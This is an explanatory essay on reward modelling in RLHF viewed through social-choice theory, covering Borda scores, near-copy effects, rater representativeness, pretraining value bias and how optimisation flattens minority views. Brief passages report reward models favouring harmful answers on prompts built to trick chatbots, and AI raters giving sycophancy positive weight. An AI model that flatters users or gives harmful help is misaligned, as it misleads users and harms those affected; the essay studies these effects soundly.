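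Adding a copy of an answer can change the winner even when raters are indifferent between the copy and the original, though. Suppose 40 of 100 raters rank the answers F, B, A, another 30 rank them A, F, B, and the last 30 rank them B, A, F. Then F beats B by 70 to 30, B beats A by 70 to 30, and A beats F by 60 to 40. Each rater is consistent, but the majorities form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. There is no majority winner, Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, and any single ranking has to overrule at least one majority. (Nash learning from human feedback, a training method built on a voting rule called maximal lotteries, avoids this by letting the model mix its answers.) The Borda scores are again 55 for F, 50 for B and 45 for A. Adding a copy of A that raters cannot tell from the original lowers F to 50 and raises B to 56.7, because B's 70-to-30 win over A now counts twice.

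*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) uses a population of this shape, with some randomness in the raters' choices, to prove that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies. The researchers also tested the effect on neural networks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of rater, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average score. Once the researchers added near-copies, art scored highest. They built the imbalance deliberately, so the test shows that the effect can occur in a trained reward model. They draw no conclusion about how common it is.

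Ordinary training data is likely to contain near-copies. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to give the same few answers in many forms, varying the order, length or wording. The number of versions of the case against votes at 16 that raters see therefore depends partly on how often the model writing the drafts repeats that case in different forms.

As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose giving each answer less weight in the fit the more closely other answers resemble it. They prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores, as long as raters barely distinguish the copy from the original. In the Paris test, the weighted scores stayed roughly the same. The condition matters in the example with the clumsy rewording, where giving A and its copy half a normal answer's weight each would still leave A ahead of F, by 55 to 53.3. The developer also has to choose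 a measure of resemblance, and two answers can share most of their wording while taking opposite sides.

"Training toward the majority" is therefore a misleading name for the method. A pooled reward model can favour a compromise over the majority winner, the majority's view over the compromise, or a minority's view that comes in two versions. Halpern and colleagues say the rule tends to favour broad acceptance over deep support, and they repeat the classic complaint that this rewards bland candidates. The complaint applies only partly to B, because a balanced answer on the voting age may be exactly what a reader needs. But the Borda rule would give an empty answer the same score if raters ranked it in the same place.

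### Overruling every rater

Borda's rule at least respects unanimity. If every rater ranks $y$ above $z$, $y$ beats more rivals than $z$ on every ballot, so its score is higher. But the theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model calculates scores from features that answers share, so it can't raise one answer's score without affecting others.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear reward model can violate unanimity by scoring one answer above another that every rater prefers. Such a model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and training adjusts only the weights. The paper's counterexample has three pairs of nearly identical answers. A majority of raters rank the pairs in one order and the rest rank them in reverse, but everyone agrees on which answer is better in one of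 the pairs. That answer has slightly less of one feature and slightly more of another than the other answer in its pair. The big differences between the pairs largely determine the weights, and those weights give the worse answer the higher score.

Suppose the two features are length and clarity, and longer answers usually win. A reward model that has learned to reward length may score the longer of two nearly identical answers higher, even though every rater chose the shorter one because it was a little clearer. Adjusting the weights to correct this pair would worsen the fit on many comparisons where the differences are larger.

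Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels recovers the majority's ranking whenever there is one and the linear model can express it. They also prove that every linear rule that uses only which option the majority prefers in each pair, as this training does, can overrule a unanimous vote. Their own rule requires the ranking to respect unanimous choices, then fills it from the top, each time placing the option with the highest Copeland score that the features allow. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority rankings less often than the Bradley-Terry fit on synthetic and real preference data, but this algorithm is also limited to linear reward models.

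Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that the failure extends to richer kinds of reward model, but they don't expect perfect unanimity to be common. On contested questions, any unanimity will mostly concern matters other than the dispute itself. For example, people on both sides of the voting-age debate may agree that an insulting version of F is worse than a civil one, and a developer would want the reward model to get at least that right.

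### Strength of feeling and the loss of welfare

A comparison does not record how much the choice matters to the rater, so a reward model can favour the answer that does less good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information annoys 80 well-off pupils, who lose one point each, and helps 20 poorer pupils, who gain 20 points each. The average gain is 3.2 points per pupil, but 80 of the 100 pupils prefer the answer without the information, so the reward model learns to favour leaving it out.

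Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations that produce identical data. If we apply their construction to F and A, everybody in the first population mildly prefers F, with a lead of 0.69 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and picks it two times in three. In the second, half the people prefer F so strongly that they practically always pick it, while the other half prefer A by 0.69 and pick F one time in three. Both populations pick F in two-thirds of comparisons, but F's average lead is 0.69 in the first and can be as large as one likes in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to people.

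Some developers collect strength ratings, but keeping them would help only if different raters meant the same thing by "strongly". Halpern and colleagues mention another possible signal, how long raters take to decide.

Strong feelings may not deserve extra weight on contested questions. The poorer pupils in the Pell Grant example have more at stake, but in a dispute over abortion, the people with the strongest feelings may just be the most partisan. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda's rule limits their influence because it counts only where each rater ranks an answer. The drawback is that a serious harm to a few people can count as no more than a low ranking.

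Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average welfare this lack of information can cost. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assume that a person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y) - u(z))\big)$. The number $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. The distortion of a method is then

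$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest average utility that any choice could achieve}}{\text{average utility of what the method chooses}}$$

A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the welfare that was available. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

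At $\eta = 5$, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The limit is then about 2.5, which means that whatever method the developer uses, some population gets only about 40% of the achievable average.

For large $\eta$, the worst case under Borda's rule is at least about twice this minimum and grows no faster than $\eta^2$. Nash learning achieves the minimum. These limits do not depend on the number of candidate answers, whereas in classical voting theory the unavoidable loss grows with the number of candidates. The improvement comes from the raters' inconsistency. People who care little about a choice waver more often than people who care a lot, so the vote totals partly reflect how strongly people feel.

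RLHF does worse in this analysis once the penalty for moving away from the starting model applies. Gölz and colleagues compare its result with the best any model could achieve while staying equally close to the starting model. By that comparison, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and it may have no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not independent draws. These are worst cases over all conceivable populations and do not predict the loss in an ordinary one. Researchers still disagree about how to judge RLHF by this measure. Halpern and colleagues' survey lists a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

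### How closely real reward models follow the theorem

No developer meets the conditions of the Borda theorem. Procaccia and colleagues point out that if a language model writes fresh answers for each comparison, each answer appears in only one. It therefore has no win rate of its own, and the reward model has to estimate its score from similar texts. The candidates in the election are then more like kinds of answer than particular answers. Votes on one question may also affect scores on another. If a developer has few comparisons about the voting age, the scores for F, A and B will reflect what raters chose on other political topics, including whether they liked answers that took a side.

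Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem in an artificial setting where each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone, while options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half of the population and nothing to the other half. These divisive options therefore had the highest average value. The fitted scores instead closely followed the Borda scores, which rank the divisive options below many that were worth less on average.

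They also trained reward models based on language models on real human judgements from Anthropic. In half of the data, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases. One trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so in 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The model trained on the pooled judgements did so in 25.1%. This shows that pooling judgements made by two conflicting standards can produce a compromise between them, even when nobody has specified how to weigh them. It does not establish that the pooled scores followed Borda's rule.

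Siththaranjan and colleagues found a way to detect the conflict. Their alternative reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the ranges widened when they pooled the two kinds of judgement. They also ranked answers by the low end of the range, which penalises answers that do badly by either standard. This cut the failure rate of one version from 32.1% to 13.4% without making it worse at judging helpfulness.

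They also identify a condition under which pooling is harmless. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average value if people's opinions vary around that average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. This may be roughly true of two summaries of the same article. It is unlikely to hold for F and A, because the people who like one tend to dislike the other, and opinions of B probably vary less than opinions of F or A.

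None of these experiments used human raters divided over a political question, so the worked examples show which scores the standard training objective favors but cannot predict those of a particular commercial reward model. The theorem also covers only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning responds to the gaps between them and can amplify a small lead. A developer could check the order fairly easily by asking a few hundred people to rank the same handful of answers on several contested questions. Comparing the Borda scores and majority winners from these rankings with the reward model's order would show where the three disagree.

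## Whose approval a reward model records

A reward model's scores depend on who the raters are as well as on how their choices are combined. In the voting-age examples, 100 imagined raters stood in for the public. A developer who reads a real score as public approval has to assume that the raters resemble the public, that they judged by their own standards, and that the reward model learned its values only from their choices. In practice, developers recruit whoever is available, give them instructions, and build the reward model from a language model whose earlier training (pretraining) has already made it favour some words and ideas over others.

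### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

A reward model cannot fill in a questionnaire, but researchers can have it score every possible answer to a survey question. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this with seven open reward models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the questions came from OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with the answers of 60 social groups. For a question $q$, Elle turned the scores of the options into shares:

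$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Elle then compared these shares with the proportions of each group that picked each option, measuring agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reward model scores "yes" one point above "no", its share for "yes" is 73%. If 60% of a group said yes, the model's agreement with that group on that question is 0.87.

The overall level of agreement depended mainly on which reward model Elle tested, but the groups ranked in a similar order across all seven. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The scores came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. Elle tried three ways of telling the reward models to answer as a member of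 a given group. These instructions had small effects, and most reward models matched the group better without them.

The ranking may partly reflect the method. A reward model that scores the options almost equally produces nearly equal shares, which resemble the answers of an evenly divided group more than those of a group whose members mostly agree. Strong partisans could rank low for this reason alone. Most of Elle's data also dates from the third quarter of 2024.

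In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models for political bias. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

The researchers then trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of everyday facts, scientific facts and common misconceptions. They removed the little political content they found, but the models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. A simple model that uses only short sequences of words showed a similar lean on one dataset but not on the other three, so wording does not explain most of the effect. The lean was strong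 on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes the right-leaning statements scored higher.

Many of the paired statements express values, and facts about chemistry cannot show whether taxes should rise, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the truth leans left. Fulay and colleagues did not settle the cause.

Both studies tested UltraRM and an OpenAssistant reward model built on the DeBERTa language model. These models leaned left on the paired statements, yet they belong to the group whose scores came closest to the views of less educated Southerners. The findings are compatible, because the Pew questions also cover science and personal relationships, and Elle's ranking averages over seven reward models. But the findings show that different tests can find different political positions in the same reward model.

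### Values from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied how much a reward model retains from its base language model after training on human choices. They tested ten leading open reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, some of the same researchers had compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom".

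The newer study used 54 such questions and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (achievement, ability, freedom) or communion (love, family, friendship). When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of five and zero for Gemma and 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama. The study found the same pattern in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words before any reward training.

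To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In other runs, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but reward models built on Qwen, a third family of language models, continued to differ from those built on Llama or Gemma. Two publicly available reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their developers had used a method that preserves some of the original language model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

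Pretraining also affects the finished model by a second route. The reinforcement learning objective described earlier, an average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $Z_x$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. A lean from pretraining can enter through the starting model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and again through $r$, because the developer also built the reward model from a pretrained model. Raising $\beta$ weakens the penalty, which reduces the influence of $\pi_{\text{base}}$ but gives more weight to $r$.

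Pretraining is therefore a plausible source of the political lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models trained on almost purely non-political facts. But Christian and colleagues measured agency and communion in mostly one-word answers, and a preference for "freedom" over "love" does not indicate a left or right political lean. A direct test would be to train reward models from several base models on identical political comparisons and check whether they rank answers such as F and A differently.

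### Choosing the raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes early raters as a narrow and unrepresentative set of crowdworkers. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from the UK and the US matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked them to discuss controversial subjects or things that mattered to them in some of these conversations. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can select raters and compare the results.

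Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities out of 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Value alignment averaged only 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. The choice of raters should therefore matter less for a request to explain photosynthesis than for one about abortion. The choice of raters also affects which questions get rated, since Kirk and colleagues found that some groups were more likely than others to raise particular topics.

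*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted all sides of an issue, and a few wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness was suppressing. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Limits on harmful content were favoured by 65% of those who mentioned them and opposed by 23%. The figures are approximate, because two people who independently coded the same answers agreed only moderately, and the answers averaged 40 words.

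These answers show that raters differ, but not that the differences reach a trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers that a model without safety filtering gave to gender-related prompts, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters of the same answer differed in about 85% of cases. By the researchers' estimates, men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

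The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models separately on the ratings of different groups, with equal numbers of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' ratings scored higher than models trained on Black raters'. These differences were modest, about three to five percentage points, but they came from changing only whose ratings the models learned from.

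The direction of the differences is harder to interpret because another language model, GPT-4o mini, scored the results, and its scoring of emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but it doesn't show that one group's ratings produce a better model. Agreement within each group was also low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most of the training used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

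### Scales, disagreement and instructions

Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the ratings while keeping the raters the same. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with models without fine-tuning, while training on the same ratings converted to agree or disagree reduced it by 0.198. How they handled disagreement between raters made a larger difference.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
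|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating of each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating of each answer | 0.158 |
| One rater per answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The last method must have discarded most of the data, since raters rarely agreed completely, so its poor result may be weak evidence about consensus. Lost data is a less convincing explanation for majority voting's result, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping them all. A strong objection from one rater in three lowers an average but disappears in a majority vote. Borda's rule and Copeland's differ in a similar way. Keeping every rating still pools the raters, and a reduction in toxicity does not measure how well a model represents them on abortion or taxes.

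Raters also follow instructions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that OpenAI asked the raters for Ouyang and colleagues' model to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then merged these judgements into one score. Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so a participant who rated a balanced answer such as B highly could not have been following an instruction like OpenAI's to reward humility.

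Some evidence suggests that people want balance without being told to. In the PRISM survey, 18% of participants objected to an AI model that is biased or tries to influence its users, and only 1% wanted one. But one participant complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another of a "woke/liberal" one. If both were told to prefer unbiased answers, they could still make opposite choices.

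Written instructions do not fully control AI raters either. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution of Anthropic's assistant Claude, a long document on how it should behave, into 329 separately scored criteria. They had three open language models rank answers using the constitution as guidance, then estimated how much weight each model's rankings gave to some of the criteria. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma's rankings, a weight near zero in Qwen's and a negative weight in those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

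### From a reward to a trained model's politics

A political lean in the reward affects users only if it carries over to the model they talk to. Gaebler and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by varying the lean. Their reward is a weighted sum of the scores on the criteria, two of which measure how far an answer argues for liberal or conservative positions. The researchers raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and left everything else unchanged. They then fine-tuned the language model on the highest-scoring answer to each question from a fixed set of candidates. They repeated this with different weights, shifting them in both directions.

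The test used 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics. The answers of all three models moved in the direction of the weights, including on topics left out of training. A separate language model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer more. By this measure, changing the two weights moved the models across a range comparable to the spread among existing open and commercial models. For Gemma and Qwen, the range reached or passed both ends of that spread.

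No human raters helped set this reward, and the researchers selected from ready-made answers instead of running reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how strong a lean ordinary raters would produce. It does show that a developer can change a model's politics through two weights in a reward, without writing any political instructions, and that the change spreads to subjects the training never covered.

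A second experiment in the same study used biased comparisons and ordinary reward models. The task was to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice, trained reward models on the labels, and fine-tuned language models on the highest-scoring answers. As the bias in the labels grew, so did the share of stereotypical recommendations. The bias also appeared in film recommendations, although the altered labels concerned only jobs. A reward model can learn a consistent pattern in a few raters' prejudices or political sympathies and apply it elsewhere.

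### What outsiders cannot check

The studies that scored statements or words with existing reward models all used open models. Those that Christian and colleagues compared have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the three language models that Gaebler and colleagues trained have between 12 and 20 billion. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma language models tended to grow with size, which gives no reason to expect it to disappear in larger systems. But applying this trend to larger systems is an extrapolation, and commercial developers may use far more comparisons than the 100,000 that nearly eliminated the difference in the small models.

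Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that developers disclose little about this stage of training. The public generally cannot find out who the raters were for a current commercial assistant, what guidance they received, how many of their comparisons concerned contested questions, or which language model the reward model was built from. Researchers can measure the finished assistant's political lean, but that does not show where the lean came from, because later training and written rules also shape the assistant's answers. A developer could settle much of the question by running Fulay and colleagues' paired statements through its own reward model and publishing the scores by topic.

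### What better sampling can repair

If the raters are unrepresentative, a developer can recruit more representative ones. Suppose 70% of a developer's raters prefer F to A, but only 45% of the public does. If these are the only two answers, F's fitted score is 0.85 higher than A's. A representative sample would instead put A ahead by 0.20. Reweighting the existing raters' votes would do the same, provided that the raters in each camp resemble the members of the public in that camp. Either correction would reverse the model's default answer, and no change to the training method could substitute for it.

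Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, who are otherwise severe critics of the method, call finding representative raters a relatively straightforward problem. PRISM's costs support that view, since its 1,500 participants earned about £16,000 in total, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes. But census-matched samples were available only for the UK and the US, and only by age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues had to set up 33 separate national studies to cover other countries, and their participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Matching on age and gender also doesn't guarantee a match on opinions about the voting age, given how much people within each of Ali and colleagues' groups disagreed. A developer with users in many countries must also decide which public the sample should represent, a choice that sampling methods can't settle.

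Representative raters would not remove what the reward model inherits from pretraining. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, the gap narrowed with more comparisons, and nothing suggests that a more representative set of the same size would have done better. Raters told to reward caution will also do so even if they are a perfect cross-section of the public. Comparisons also leave out the conditions people attach to their wishes. Several PRISM participants wanted a model to behave one way by default and another way on request, but raters cannot express this by choosing between two answers unless the request itself spells out the difference.

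Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a reward model favors a single answer even when its raters are diverse. They recruited 20 Malaysians from the country's main ethnic groups and had three of them judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one answer. However, the raters accepted about 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. The study shows that people often accept several answers when asked what they can accept, but the 79% figure alone does not show that the extra answers reflect distinct cultural views.

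Chua and colleagues' argument does not depend on that percentage. One person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Recruiting more people from Sabah might move 1963 ahead of 1957 in the scores, but the developer still could not tell from the scores whether the second-place answer is wrong or one that many people have good reason to give.

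## How minority views are lost in training

Suppose a developer has recruited a representative set of raters. Out of every 100, 60 prefer the case for lowering the voting age and 40 prefer the case against, the same split as in the public. The finished model may still argue for lowering it almost every time someone asks. Flattening means that minority views appear in a model's output less often than people hold them, or not at all. Better sampling can't prevent it, because it can happen later, when the developer turns votes into training labels, and again when an algorithm trains the model on the resulting scores.

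### When the majority's choice becomes the label

A developer who has several ratings of the same pair can keep them all or record only the majority's choice. If the developer keeps all 100 votes on F and A, F's reward lead of 0.405 correctly predicts the 60-40 split. If the developer records only that F won, the data contain no votes for A and look the same as they would after a 99-1 split. A larger lead for F then always fits the data better, because any finite lead still predicts some votes for A, so the lead the reward model learns depends on when training stops.

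Under majority labelling, paying for more raters per pair makes the minority harder to see. Suppose the developer has many pairs, each with one version of F and one of A. If three randomly chosen raters vote on each pair, F wins about 65% of the pairs, because at least two of the three raters will often be A supporters. With 101 raters per pair, F would win about 98%.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied the effect of such labels in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified their label. They disagreed on almost half of the training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive". Among pairs of annotators who split between these two labels, 73% had marked substantially overlapping words,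 and some had marked exactly the same ones. This suggests that they read the post in the same way but had different thresholds for hate speech, so carelessness is a poor explanation for most of the disagreement.

The researchers trained three classifiers, which label text rather than generate it. One learned from the majority labels, one learned from the share of votes for each label, and one had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, which the researchers averaged. The first classifier matched the majority label on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones, and the other two did no better on the disputed posts. But matching the majority label is the wrong test of whether a classifier has kept the minority's view, because predicting the minority's label lowers the score.

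When the classifier trained on majority labels misclassified a post that divided people between hate speech and offensive, it gave an average probability of 71% to a label that at most one of the three annotators had chosen. The classifier with separate outputs gave 50%. Majority labels thus made the classifier overconfident about disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues did not test reward models and present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

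Keeping only the winning answer to each prompt can hide support for the runner-up. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the third of the three answers won on only 14 of 107 prompts, although at least two of the three raters accepted it on 73. Tie-breaking may explain some of this gap, since answers tied for first place on 44 prompts. All three raters accepted more than one answer on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected from random acceptance at the same overall rate. The researchers trained no model, so their figures describe what a developer discards from the data, not which views a trained model would omit.

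### How optimisation widens a lead

A developer who keeps every vote can still lose the minority's view in the reinforcement learning step. For F and A, the exact solution of the training objective given earlier reduces to

$$\frac{\pi(F)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(F)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)} \cdot e^{\beta\,(r(F) - r(A))}$$

The reward gap for a 60-40 split is $\ln 1.5$, so the last factor equals $1.5^{\beta}$. If the starting model writes only F and A, and writes them equally often, F's share after training depends on $\beta$ as follows.

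| Raters who prefer F | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only $\beta = 1$ reproduces the raters' split. Developers have no particular reason to choose that value, because they set $\beta$ to get good answers without strange text. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that the weight on the penalty is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between 10 and 100. They prove the result for both RLHF and direct preference optimisation.

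The starting model can slow or speed up this process. If it writes F in 20% of runs, F's share becomes 27% at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 5$ and 94% at $\beta = 10$. Strong optimisation can therefore reverse the starting model's lean as well as exaggerate the raters' preference.

The answer that takes over also need not be the majority's favourite. A pooled reward model ranks answers roughly by their Borda scores, so it can score the balanced answer B 0.53 higher than F even when 55 of 100 raters prefer F to B. If B and F start out equally likely, a $\beta$ of 10 then produces B in more than 99% of runs. Halpern and colleagues point out that optimisation can magnify an error in combining the raters' judgements, even one that looked minor in the scores.

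Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without changing the language model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats both methods as ways of reweighting the starting model towards high-reward answers, with the number of samples in place of $\beta$. Suppose the model writes F and A equally often and every version of F scores slightly higher than every version of A. If the developer draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the result is A only when all 16 are versions of A, which happens once in 65,536 requests. A lead of 0.04 for F, from a 51-49 split, has the same effect as a lead of 4.

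These calculations describe an ideal endpoint that real training usually doesn't reach. The formula shows which direction training pushes a model and how quickly a small lead can grow. Finding out how far training actually moved a model requires sampling from the finished model.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Preference collapse occurs when a model favours the answers with the highest reward more than the raters' split supports. The term comes from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses it more narrowly, for the extreme case in which the minority's preference practically disappears. The paper begins with a 51-49 split, where the best strategy for maximising the reward with no penalty is to give the 51% answer every time.

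The usual penalty prevents this, but it pulls the model towards its starting point rather than towards the raters' split. If the starting model gives A a 1% chance and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A less than 1%, even though 40% of raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues found very uneven starting points when they had Meta's Llama-2-7B write two responses to each prompt. The model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even.

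That finding is weaker evidence about views than it seems. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so longer texts are nearly always less probable, and Xiao and colleagues themselves suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance. A model can also express one view in many ways, so comparing the probabilities of two particular texts does not show how often the model argues for either side.

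Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \quad\text{which has the solution}\quad \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

The term $-\log \pi$ is large for improbable answers, so the model gains by spreading its probability across answers. With a gap of 0.405 between F and A, the solution gives exactly 60-40, whatever the starting model preferred. Xiao and colleagues prove that the only other penalties of this general type that achieve the match are variants with extra terms that don't affect the result. The proof assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one.

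The pure form of the method produced gibberish, because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless and a reward for variety encourages the model to spread its output over them. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when text is predictable. For OPT-1.3B, another Meta model, perplexity was about 7 after standard training and 2,344 after preference matching. They then restricted the variety term to texts to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability, and applied the ordinary penalty to the rest. With this version, both models wrote readable text and their preferences were closer to the reward model's. The researchers' measure of mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama's answers also more than doubled in length.

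Preference matching reproduces the reward model's preferences, which are not always the public's. In the earlier example where 55 raters rank the answers F, B, A and 45 rank them B, A, F, the fitted scores would make the model give B in 55% of runs, F in 33% and A in 12%, although 55% of raters put F first and none put A first. Near-copies again distort the result. If 60% of raters prefer F to A but A comes in two wordings that raters like equally well, the two wordings together receive 57% of the output. Xiao and colleagues want to match preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer, so a developer would still have to decide which questions are contested.

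Slocum and colleagues propose a related correction with an adjustable reward for variety. In theory, it can give each view its proportional share, but quality declined as variety increased, so they got the best results from a setting between standard training and full proportionality. They also point out that sharpening can be useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. If only 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a sum, a model that reproduced their split would give a wrong answer 40% of the time.

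### Four ways a view can disappear

So far, losing a view has meant that it turns up in fewer runs. That is only one of four losses, which A can illustrate:

- The model never gives the case against votes at 16.
- The model gives it less often than people hold it, for instance in 2 runs out of 100 when 40% of the public agree with it.
- The model mentions it weakly or in its opponents' words, such as "some people worry that teenagers are too immature", and leaves out the argument that voting belongs with the other rights and duties of adulthood.
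- The model cannot write a good version of it even when a user asks for one.

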